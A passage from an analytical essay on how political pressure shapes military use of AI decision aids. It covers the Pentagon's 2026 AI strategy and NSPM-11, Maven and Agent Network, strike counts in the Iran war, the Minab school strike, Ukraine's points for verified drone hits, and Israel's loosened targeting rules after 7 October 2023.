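The third argument, that the old procedures measure paperwork and not safety, has the best evidence. Officials must certify that software is secure before it can run on a government network, and a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. The procedure suited systems that rarely changed, but AI companies update their models every few months, so the version under review is often obsolete before officials finish. Kane and Chaudhry, who oppose much of the strategy, call the barriers it targeted "long overdue for removal".

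Kane and Chaudhry object that Hegseth put two different checks on the same list. Security accreditation tests whether software endangers the network, while capability evaluation tests whether it does what the supplier claims and when it fails. They would speed up accreditation by giving provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously, but they would not relax capability evaluation. An evaluation of this kind found that Maven was well behind human analysts at identifying objects. They also cite a benchmark on which leading language models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Such scores date quickly, which is a good reason to test every release. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, partly because soldiers won't use tools they distrust.

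The measures that Hegseth favours do not measure safety either. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the waiver board, boasted that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). A press release covered by DefenseScoop (2026) announced that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, within five months. Neither figure measures how often the output was wrong. The Pentagon has already learned from its data platform Advana that heavy use can mislead. Advana had many users and applications but became a "victim of its own success", and the department had to restructure it. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO conceded in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that some of those applications, though valuable to their users, may not have served the department as a whole.

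The last argument is that voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, so an unelected test engineer who delays a system because it seems too risky is taking a decision that belongs to politicians. President Trump drew on the same idea in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he traced an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process down to the troops. Few critics deny that elected leaders may choose to run a risk, but they can reply that choosing a risk requires some idea of its size. A secretary can use his authority to field an aid that he knows is wrong one time in ten, but if he waives the test that would measure the error rate, he is guessing at the risk and overruling an engineer who was trying to inform his decision.

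Voters also elect Congress, and in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both want legislators involved. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limits on national security AI. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports making commanders accountable but says this works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances, and he doubts that the Trump White House does.

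### How much of this is populist

One passage of Hegseth's memorandum comes close to the populist picture of an obstructive elite. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He banned models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as another primary criterion for buying models. He also ordered "any lawful use" contracts in the same passage, so he treated a supplier's restrictions as a kind of ideology too, whatever the supplier's reasons.

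Hegseth was blunter when he launched the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. He promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress" and said "we are blowing up" the barriers, according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's own news service. Lopez summarised this as eliminating "naysayers". Hegseth then declared that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that responsible AI would now mean truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully.

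The attack on "equitable" AI shows how this language can remove a technical check. The Pentagon adopted "equitable" as one of its five principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term, meaning that developers should try to minimise unintended bias. In a targeting aid, bias is a form of error. Software that more often mistakes men in one region's traditional dress for fighters will lead forces to target the wrong people, so testing for that bias is ordinary quality control. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon stopped such tests because of the speech, but an engineer who proposes one now has to explain why it isn't DEI.

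Most of the memorandum is not populist. Its arguments about competition with China, access to data, computing power and hiring would fit in a strategy from almost any recent administration, and Hegseth relied on a data-sharing order from May 2021, when Joe Biden was president. Steckler notes that generals, politicians and industrialists have called for faster procurement for decades. Complaints about bureaucracy are just as old, and people can make them without believing that bureaucrats are corrupt. Hegseth attacked an obstructive elite but never claimed to speak for a wronged people, which is the other half of a populist argument. The heroes of his memorandum are "warfighters" and technology companies.

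The label "populist" fits the passage on responsible AI and parts of the speech, but not much of the rest. If a 12-month test could be done in two, the Pentagon can shorten it without changing what it measures, but a faster test would not answer an accusation of ideology.

The timing suggests that domestic politics caused the change. Hegseth issued the strategy seven weeks before the war with Iran began, and competition with China had not suddenly worsened. He also imposed it from above. But he announced it at a technology company founded by Elon Musk, thanked Musk, and said that Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, would soon join GenAI.mil. Lobbying by suppliers would explain the 30-day rule at least as well as populism does. It is a weaker explanation for "any lawful use", which takes away a power that suppliers had. Nobody can yet test whether a different government would reverse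 the strategy while the threat stayed the same.

### The June memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It replaced one from the Biden administration and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Trump named four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he defined each word:

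- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

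Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment, so the president required in June something that his defense secretary had said in January could be imperfect. The two positions are compatible because Trump gave no figures. "A level of performance" could mean 95 per cent accuracy in fog or 30 per cent, and an agency that fielded a system with either could claim to comply.

Assurance in this memorandum also means protection from interference by suppliers. In the same paragraph, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system that American forces depend on. Elsewhere he told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy. Many saw this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such protection keeps soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of a battle, but it does not make the tool more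 accurate.

Nguyen reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, with no trade-off between them. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy and thinks the problem is the gap between the memorandum's wording and what people expect this administration to do. Kane and Chaudhry are harsher, pointing out that Trump named no office to carry out the assurance work and directed no money to it. They also blame him for requiring new models within a month, but Hegseth set that deadline. Trump asked for the most advanced models "without delay" and set no specific deadline.

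Trump set two deadlines for safeguards. By 3 September the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. By 3 October the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit standard methods for testing AI. The testing methods could matter a great deal for decision aids because they would give buyers a common way to compare error rates. The revised directive would matter less unless it covers more than the old one, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. No update to the directive seems to have appeared by late 2026. The testing methods may exist but be classified, since Trump asked for them at "appropriate classification levels".

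There is little sign that the June memorandum changed practice, and the department began with few people to carry it out. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. That spring the office began to write clearer testing procedures, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. The obvious alternative, the Pentagon's operational test office, had also faced cuts, and GAO warned that it would struggle to oversee weapons testing if the cuts continued.

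### What the board and the demonstrations have produced

Hegseth gave each of the seven flagship projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold an initial demonstration with its intended users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

The second claim is too strong. In late June the Department of War had announced one of the projects in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network is a decision aid in the strict sense. Its software agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It uses technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, and three regional commands are partners. The department said that the system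 does not select or strike targets by itself, and promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and less risk of collateral harm. It published no accuracy figure, test result or account of a commander using the system. The announcement shows that the project existed, but it was not the demonstration Hegseth had ordered.

If Agent Network works as described, the human check will become the slowest step, and the monthly speed reports will show this. The number of agents is another difficulty. An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that offices across the department were enthusiastically building their own agents, but that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge and governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

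GenAI.mil has produced the most results, but even there the Pentagon has moved more slowly than Hegseth wanted. In January he said that Grok would go live on the portal that month. It arrived about seven months late, on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both are cleared only for unclassified work on the portal, and ChatGPT's tasks include planning, policy and travel forms. The Pentagon opened its classified networks sooner, increasing the number of approved suppliers of advanced models from one to eight on 1 May. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in the staff, infrastructure or legal capacity needed to evaluate what those suppliers deliver.

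The Barrier Removal Board is harder to judge because no specific waiver seems to have become public. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting a necessary clear-out of old rules, but they don't name a rule it waived. They also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting a security authorisation in under six months. Either the board had not yet reached the slowest procedure or its waivers had made little difference to it. Without a list of waivers, outsiders cannot tell whether the board has excused a chatbot from duplicate paperwork or a targeting aid from an accuracy test, and the risks would be very different.

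Congress has set some requirements that the board cannot waive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to write standards and set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating AI. The act also provided for a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a subcommittee to decide who is responsible for overseeing it. But missed deadlines can weaken a law even without a waiver. When Kane and Chaudhry checked in August, the Pentagon had established none of the three, though all their deadlines had passed.

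## Demands for visible results

Hegseth's strategy judged AI projects by speed and use, both of which a department can measure in peacetime. In a war, leaders can show the number of targets struck, which is a more dramatic figure. A decision aid makes that number easier to raise, because an engineer can lengthen its list of targets by changing a setting.

### How a count lowers a threshold

A weekly count of targets struck can become a quota without anyone ordering it. A headquarters reports the number because its superiors ask for it and it is easy to collect. A minister repeats it on television as a sign of progress. If next week's figure is lower, journalists will ask what went wrong, so nobody wants to report less than this week's total.

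A force hits the obvious targets first. To keep the number of strikes up, it must search harder, hit less important things, strike the same places again or accept more doubt about what it is hitting. Accepting more doubt is easier than searching harder because it only requires lowering the confidence threshold for a strike, not more staff and time.

An invented example shows what that costs. Suppose an aid scores 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and engineers can choose between a strict threshold and a loose one:

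| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 12,000 | 21,000 |
| Other people flagged | 970 | 9,700 |
| Total names | 12,970 | 30,700 |
| Share of names that are correct | 92.5% | 68.4% |
| Time to check every name for half an hour | 6,485 hours | 15,350 hours |
| Time to check every name for 20 seconds | 72 hours | 171 hours |

*Invented figures.*

The loose threshold finds 75 per cent more fighters but wrongly flags ten times as many other people. An engineer could still truthfully call the software accurate, since even the loose threshold flags only 1 per cent of people who are not fighters. However, there are 970,000 such people, so about 9,700 of them are wrongly flagged.

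The extra names are also less accurate than the 68.4 per cent average. Loosening the threshold adds 17,730 names, of which 9,000 (about 51 per cent) belong to fighters and 8,730 do not.

Suppose that superiors expect 20,000 names. The staff cannot reach that number with the strict threshold, however hard they work, but they can easily pass it with the loose one. A minister who looks only at the total will see output more than double. The 8,730 additional errors will not appear in any report unless someone looks for them.

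If half an hour per name were enough to catch nine errors in ten, a thorough check would let through only 970 of the wrong names that pass the loose threshold, the same number that the strict one lets through with no check. But a team of 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need a month to do it. They could finish in an afternoon if they spent 20 seconds on each name. They also have little reason to be thorough, because every name they reject takes time and lowers the total. A quota therefore encourages both a looser threshold and a quicker human check, so neither can compensate for the other.

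Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). Lavender, the Israeli decision aid that scored people, is also the main reported case of a threshold being lowered to produce more targets.

### The body count in Vietnam

Body counts distorted targeting long before militaries used AI. In Vietnam, American commanders tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. They had no advancing front line to show on a map, and President Johnson's administration needed evidence of progress for an increasingly doubtful public. The number of enemy dead became the main measure of success, and officers' careers depended partly on it.

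During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,889 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported kills. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent said units often inflated body counts.

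Officers mislead headquarters both when they invent bodies and when they count dead farmers as guerrillas, but the second practice also hides killings that they may have had a reason to allow. Better record-keeping would fix the problem of invented bodies more easily than that of misidentified ones.

### Strike totals in the war on Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited by Klare. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that AI tools combined intelligence and helped assemble strike packages, the sets of aircraft and weapons for an attack. Maven also saves time on routine work. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), staff plan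 a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. These totals don't measure how many targets Maven found. Central Command had built its list of Iranian targets over decades, and the people Albergotti interviewed said the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for buildings already on a list. Maven's clearest contribution was to help staff work through Central Command's list quickly.

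Officials were keen to advertise this speed. Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. The administration also declared victory several times. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

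Leaders have ordinary reasons to publicise a large number of strikes. Doing so may frighten the enemy, reassure allies and show taxpayers what they are paying for. There is also some evidence of a political reason. In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an American official had told CNN the White House was putting intense pressure on Hegseth and Cooper to prove that the war had gone well. But the official was explaining why the two men shared so little information with the rest of the military, and did not say that anyone had demanded a certain number of strikes.

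By July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. This counts against the idea of a simple quota, because a commander who cared only about the total could have lowered the standard for a target and kept the list long. It does not show that standards were maintained during the first weeks, when the list was full and the staff were working fastest.

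### The school in Minab

American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first morning of the war. Estimates of the number killed range from 156, in O'Connor's article, to 182, an Iranian state media figure cited in Cohen's. The best-documented estimate comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

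The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. American databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Most accounts agree on this but differ about why nobody caught the error.

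Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did at Minab. In this account, the military used too little AI, since an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder similarly reports that targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

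An official who spoke to the Associated Press pointed instead to an analyst's 2019 finding that the site was a school. The finding never reached the staff who developed targets.

Cohen's sources say that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

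All three accounts could be true. The warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify a school, so commanders could have ignored them without knowing that children were there. But only Cohen's account shows a high tolerance for risk among the commanders, because it is the only one in which they knew that many entries were years old and skipped the checks anyway. That account relies on a few anonymous sources.

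A former Pentagon official gave the Associated Press a more political explanation, attributing the strike to Hegseth's emphasis on lethality and his cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth had shrunk the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, who worked there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date while he was there, so the problem predates the cuts. Nobody has shown that, without the cuts, the center would have updated the Minab entry before the strike.

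Sources also disagree about how much AI contributed. O'Connor cites press reports, based on American officials, that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, but Albergotti's sources reject that. The disagreement is partly about what counts as causing an error. Maven does not seem to have picked out the school, but it helped staff prepare so many strikes that they could give less attention to each old entry. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* notes that hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and they all needed review. Even Albergotti, who thinks AI would have caught the mistake, worries that reviewers cannot keep up with the number of targets it helps compile.

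American officers completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment in less than a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school, Cohen's sources said. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, and that officials thought human error was the likely cause. Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead a full investigation, and officials told Reuters (2026) that it could become the basis for disciplinary action.

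The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. On 19 May Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump continued to doubt that the United States was responsible. In June he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but he thought that no report could be conclusive.

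The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, despite written questions from Senator Kaine's office (2026) and other members of Congress. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month.

### Which political pressure is documented

The strongest evidence of political pressure concerns what happened after the strikes. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and found that they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The finding came from the third stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. It angered Hegseth and the White House, according to Cohen. The DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

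By early July 2026, nobody had ordered that third stage for Minab. One of Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that senior leaders did not want to repeat the previous year's embarrassment. Another official said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and the two could not run at the same time, which Cohen's source disputes. Either way, officers still launching strikes did not get a full analysis of what had gone wrong. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A damage review can lower the number of successful strikes a government claims, so a government that wants a high number has a reason to avoid a review.

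The midterm elections may also explain part of the delay. On 15 October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), published by the left-wing news site Common Dreams, reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the vote. This fits Payne's finding that presidents postpone unpopular decisions until after elections. But the report was still secret three weeks after the 3 November vote, so the election cannot explain all of the delay.

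The evidence is much weaker for the claim that political pressure loosened the checks before the strike. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council told The New Arab that the cause was a desire to turn the war into "a TV drama with big explosions". Costello opposes the war and was inferring a motive. Commanders also had a military reason to hurry, because a longer review might have lost them the element of surprise in the opening attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

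That reason fits Minab less well than it fits Khamenei, who could have left his meeting. The naval base would still have been there the next day, even if some of its boats and sailors had left. Commanders could have struck the targets likely to move and held back the old entries until someone had checked them. They did not, which suggests that they valued striking many targets on the first day, though they may have had military reasons, such as hitting the Revolutionary Guard before it could respond.

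Central Command's next steps were a partial version of the reversal test. Besides tightening its procedures, it worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the software, The Yeshiva World reported in September, relaying Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building, but it still cannot correct the official databases. Central Command tightened these checks while the conflict continued, which suggests that the enemy had not made them impossible. But the pace had also slowed since the first day, and a staff with fewer targets can spend longer on each.

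Better evidence would have to come from the planning records. The link would be clear if they showed that a political leader had set a number of targets for the first day, or that an officer had waived the warnings to reach such a number. No such record is public. The war provides good evidence that politics affected how the government reported its results, but only circumstantial evidence that politics affected how carefully it chose its targets.

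### Ukraine's points for verified hits

Ukraine explicitly rewards drone units for hitting more targets. The units upload video of their hits, officials check the footage, and the units receive points to spend on drones and other equipment through an online market called Brave1. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The government raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from two points to 12 in stages. It set the reward for capturing one several times higher because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange for its own.

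The scheme influences which available targets a crew chooses, including targets that appear in Delta, though it is not itself a decision aid. It also lets the government change priorities without issuing new orders. If Russian drone operators are causing the most harm, for example, officials can make them worth more points.

Video proof prevents much of the inflation that made the figures from Vietnam unreliable, since a crew gets no points for destroying a tank without footage of it. But footage of a hit is weaker evidence that the target was legitimate. It may not show whether a man in a field was trying to surrender, or who was inside a truck. And a crew that hits a civilian car by mistake has no reason to upload the video, so the verified record will undercount such mistakes.

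Requiring proof does not stop people from chasing points either. Some soldiers complained that units argued over who had made a kill, or hit vehicles already out of action because doing so still earned points. Such strikes waste drones but endanger few civilians.

The danger to civilians depends heavily on where the units fight. In the invented example, fighters were only 3 per cent of the population. Suppose instead that a drone unit watches a stretch of front where 900 of the 1,000 people present are enemy soldiers. The same loose threshold, which catches 70 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, would flag 630 soldiers and one civilian. A reward for more hits therefore does far less harm at a front line that most civilians have left than in a crowded city or an occupied town, where most people are civilians.

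It is less clear that the scheme was a response to domestic politics. Ukraine had suspended elections under martial law when it began, and the army had an urgent military reason to adopt it, since drones were scarce and officials wanted them to go to the units that used them best. The points also earn crews equipment that they would want regardless of what voters thought.

However, politicians have made the results very visible. Mykhailo Fedorov promoted the scheme as digital minister, announcing that participating units had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. After becoming defence minister in January 2026, he set a public goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month. This is a quota, and missing it would be awkward for him because he announced it publicly. His audience includes foreign governments that pay for Ukrainian weapons as well as Ukrainians, so some of the pressure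 on him is not domestic. The scheme is better evidence of how to keep a count accurate than of how voters affect a military's risk tolerance.

### When every strike is lawful

So far the harm has come from errors, such as a wrong name on a list or a school listed in the database as a base. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, who study international law at Israeli universities, argue that faster target production can cause great harm even when there are no errors. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises their argument, which is theoretical rather than based on data from a particular war.

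International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, never requires a force to attack every lawful target, and in practice armies leave many alone. A commander may think an attack would be cruel or achieve little, or may lack the means. Shany and Shereshevsky call this the principle of restraint. They fear that decision aids will erode it by removing the practical limit on how many targets a force can find, so that armies come closer to attacking every target the law allows.

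Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day, or 18,250 in a year. If each strike were lawful and expected to kill two civilians, striking all the analysts' targets would lead to 200 civilian deaths, and striking all the system's would lead to 36,500. The higher total would not make the strikes disproportionate under the law, because the proportionality rule compares the expected civilian harm from each attack with the military advantage of that attack.

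Demands for visible results make this worse. A commander may have good reasons to leave a lawful target alone, but doing so adds nothing to the number of targets struck. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where deep hostility weakens moral and practical restraint and encourages a force to strike as much as it can. A public that wants to see the enemy suffer can create those conditions.

One objection is that a military intent on destruction will strike as widely without AI. Allied bombers burned whole cities in the Second World War, and the United States dropped more bombs on Southeast Asia than all sides had dropped in that war. Shereshevsky accepts that this is a major open question. In a bitter urban war, states without AI might still target as widely as their staff could manage, and nobody yet knows how much less destruction this would cause than targeting with AI.

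I think the reply is weaker for armies that try to stay within the law. Bombers in the 1940s often treated a whole city as one target, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids when the military objectives inside it are clearly separate. An army that follows this rule needs a reason to hit each building, and a decision aid can supply thousands of reasons when human analysts can supply only a limited number. Opinio Juris points out that the war in Gaza damaged or destroyed more than 80 per cent of the buildings, although officials described many individual strikes as precise. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show how much would still be standing if Israel had fought without AI.

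The effect of a longer target list also depends on what a force runs out of first. A longer list means more destruction if the force is short of targets. When bombs or aircraft are scarce instead, it won't lead to more strikes, though it may help commanders choose better ones. By July the American campaign in Iran seems to have been short of targets, since Cooper's list was nearly empty while the conflict went on. Software that found more targets could then have prolonged the bombing, if leaders still wanted to bomb.

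Supporters of decision aids can also argue that better information spares civilians, so more strikes need not mean more deaths, but the early evidence for this is poor. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. The analysis cannot show that Maven increased the harm either, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017, so any change in civilian harm could reflect that decision as well as Maven.

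Shany and Shereshevsky propose tightening the law of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision aids. One version would make a strike presumptively illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target has high military value. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that the enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A government under pressure for results would also have a reason to define the term broadly, since it could then strike and count more targets.

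## Israel after 7 October 2023: a legitimacy crisis and looser rules

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the armed Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. Within seven hours the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had loosened its rules for air strikes on Gaza. Over the next few weeks, according to some of its officers, it also lowered a targeting threshold and cut the human check on targets to seconds. Militaries rarely change so many safeguards this quickly. Insiders also rarely describe such changes to journalists in this much detail, though they are less clear about the reasons for them.

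### Who lost the public's trust

Israel's army mostly kept the public's trust after failing to stop the 7 October attack. The Israel Democracy Institute's *More Israelis are optimistic about the country's future despite being at war* (2023) reports that 87 per cent of Jewish Israelis trusted the army in two surveys from 15 to 19 October, slightly more than in June. Trust in the government fell to 18 per cent among all Israelis, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2003. Among Arab citizens, 23 per cent trusted the army and 7.5 per cent trusted the government.

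Israelis noticed the army's failure and rated the security forces the least prepared of the institutions in the survey, but they gave combat troops and the police the highest marks for their response once the attack had begun. In late October, 55 per cent of Jewish Israelis trusted the heads of the army more than Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to direct the war, and 7 per cent trusted Netanyahu more, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Most Israelis Prefer to Wait Until After the War to Designate Responsibility* (2023). The gap lasted, and trust in the government was still between 20 and 28 per cent the following spring, according to INSS (2024), a security research institute in Tel Aviv.

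The legitimacy crisis was therefore the government's, and it partly predated the attack. Only 28 per cent of Jewish Israelis had trusted the government in June, when its plans to weaken the courts had bitterly divided the country. After the attack, most Jewish Israelis still trusted the generals, who had just failed them badly. Officers in that position have a strong reason to prove themselves and more freedom than usual to refuse a prime minister whom few people trust.

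About two and a half weeks after the attack, 58 per cent of Jewish Israelis thought the army was using too little firepower in Gaza and 2 per cent thought it was using too much, according to Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2023). Among Arab citizens, 51 per cent said too much. In the mid-October surveys, 48 per cent of Jewish Israelis said that planners should not consider the suffering of Palestinian civilians at all, and another 36 per cent said "not so much". Among Jews on the political right, 36.5 per cent agreed that the army should make sure it did not violate the laws of war, compared with 81 per cent on the left. A general who tightened the rules that month would have had little public support. But the army had loosened the rules before all of these polls, so they cannot show that the public asked for the change.

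### The orders of October 2023

Most public knowledge of the orders comes from a New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, describes this sequence:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Officers approve many strikes only if they expect no civilian deaths. They can sometimes risk up to five, and rarely 10 or more. |
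| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Warning shots become optional. |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day. |
| 10 October | The army drops the daily cap. |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to troops. |
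| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. |

The order of 7 October raised the civilian harm limit and gave mid-ranking officers the power to approve strikes on thousands of people and places that had never been a priority, including the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, small ammunition stores and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. They needed approval from above only if the target was near a sensitive site such as a school, and senior commanders regularly gave it. In earlier wars the army might have struck a junior fighter only when he was alone outside, but the wider list of targets and the higher limit together allowed it to bomb his home while his family and neighbours were there. Shereshevsky fears that AI will erode this kind of restraint, but here the commanders gave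 it up by order, before they had the AI-generated lists.

The Times reporters found one man whom Israel attacked under both sets of rules. In August 2014 the army wanted to strike the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas. Officers telephoned two neighbours and then dropped a small projectile on the roof, a warning known as a "roof knock". Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a jet fired at his siblings' home without warning and killed him, 20 members of his family and at least one neighbour. Both results are what one would expect from the rules. A single case cannot establish how often strikes turned out this way, but it shows that a warning that spared civilians could also let the target escape.

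Military officials described the 500-civilian cap as a precaution to limit the number of strikes in a day. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The cap would have allowed 25 strikes a day if each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025) relays a report by the Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea that the army was hitting 1,500 targets a day on 9 October. If that is right, the cap allowed an average of one endangered civilian for every three targets. Many targets were probably empty, but the cap would still have slowed the campaign had it not been removed.

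The army also allowed a few strikes that it expected to endanger more than 100 civilians, if senior generals or sometimes political leaders approved. Officers involved in choosing targets said one of these was the 31 October strike on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in the Jabalia refugee camp. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* puts the death toll at 126 or more civilians, 68 of them children. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere.

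### A shortage of targets and a poor count of civilians

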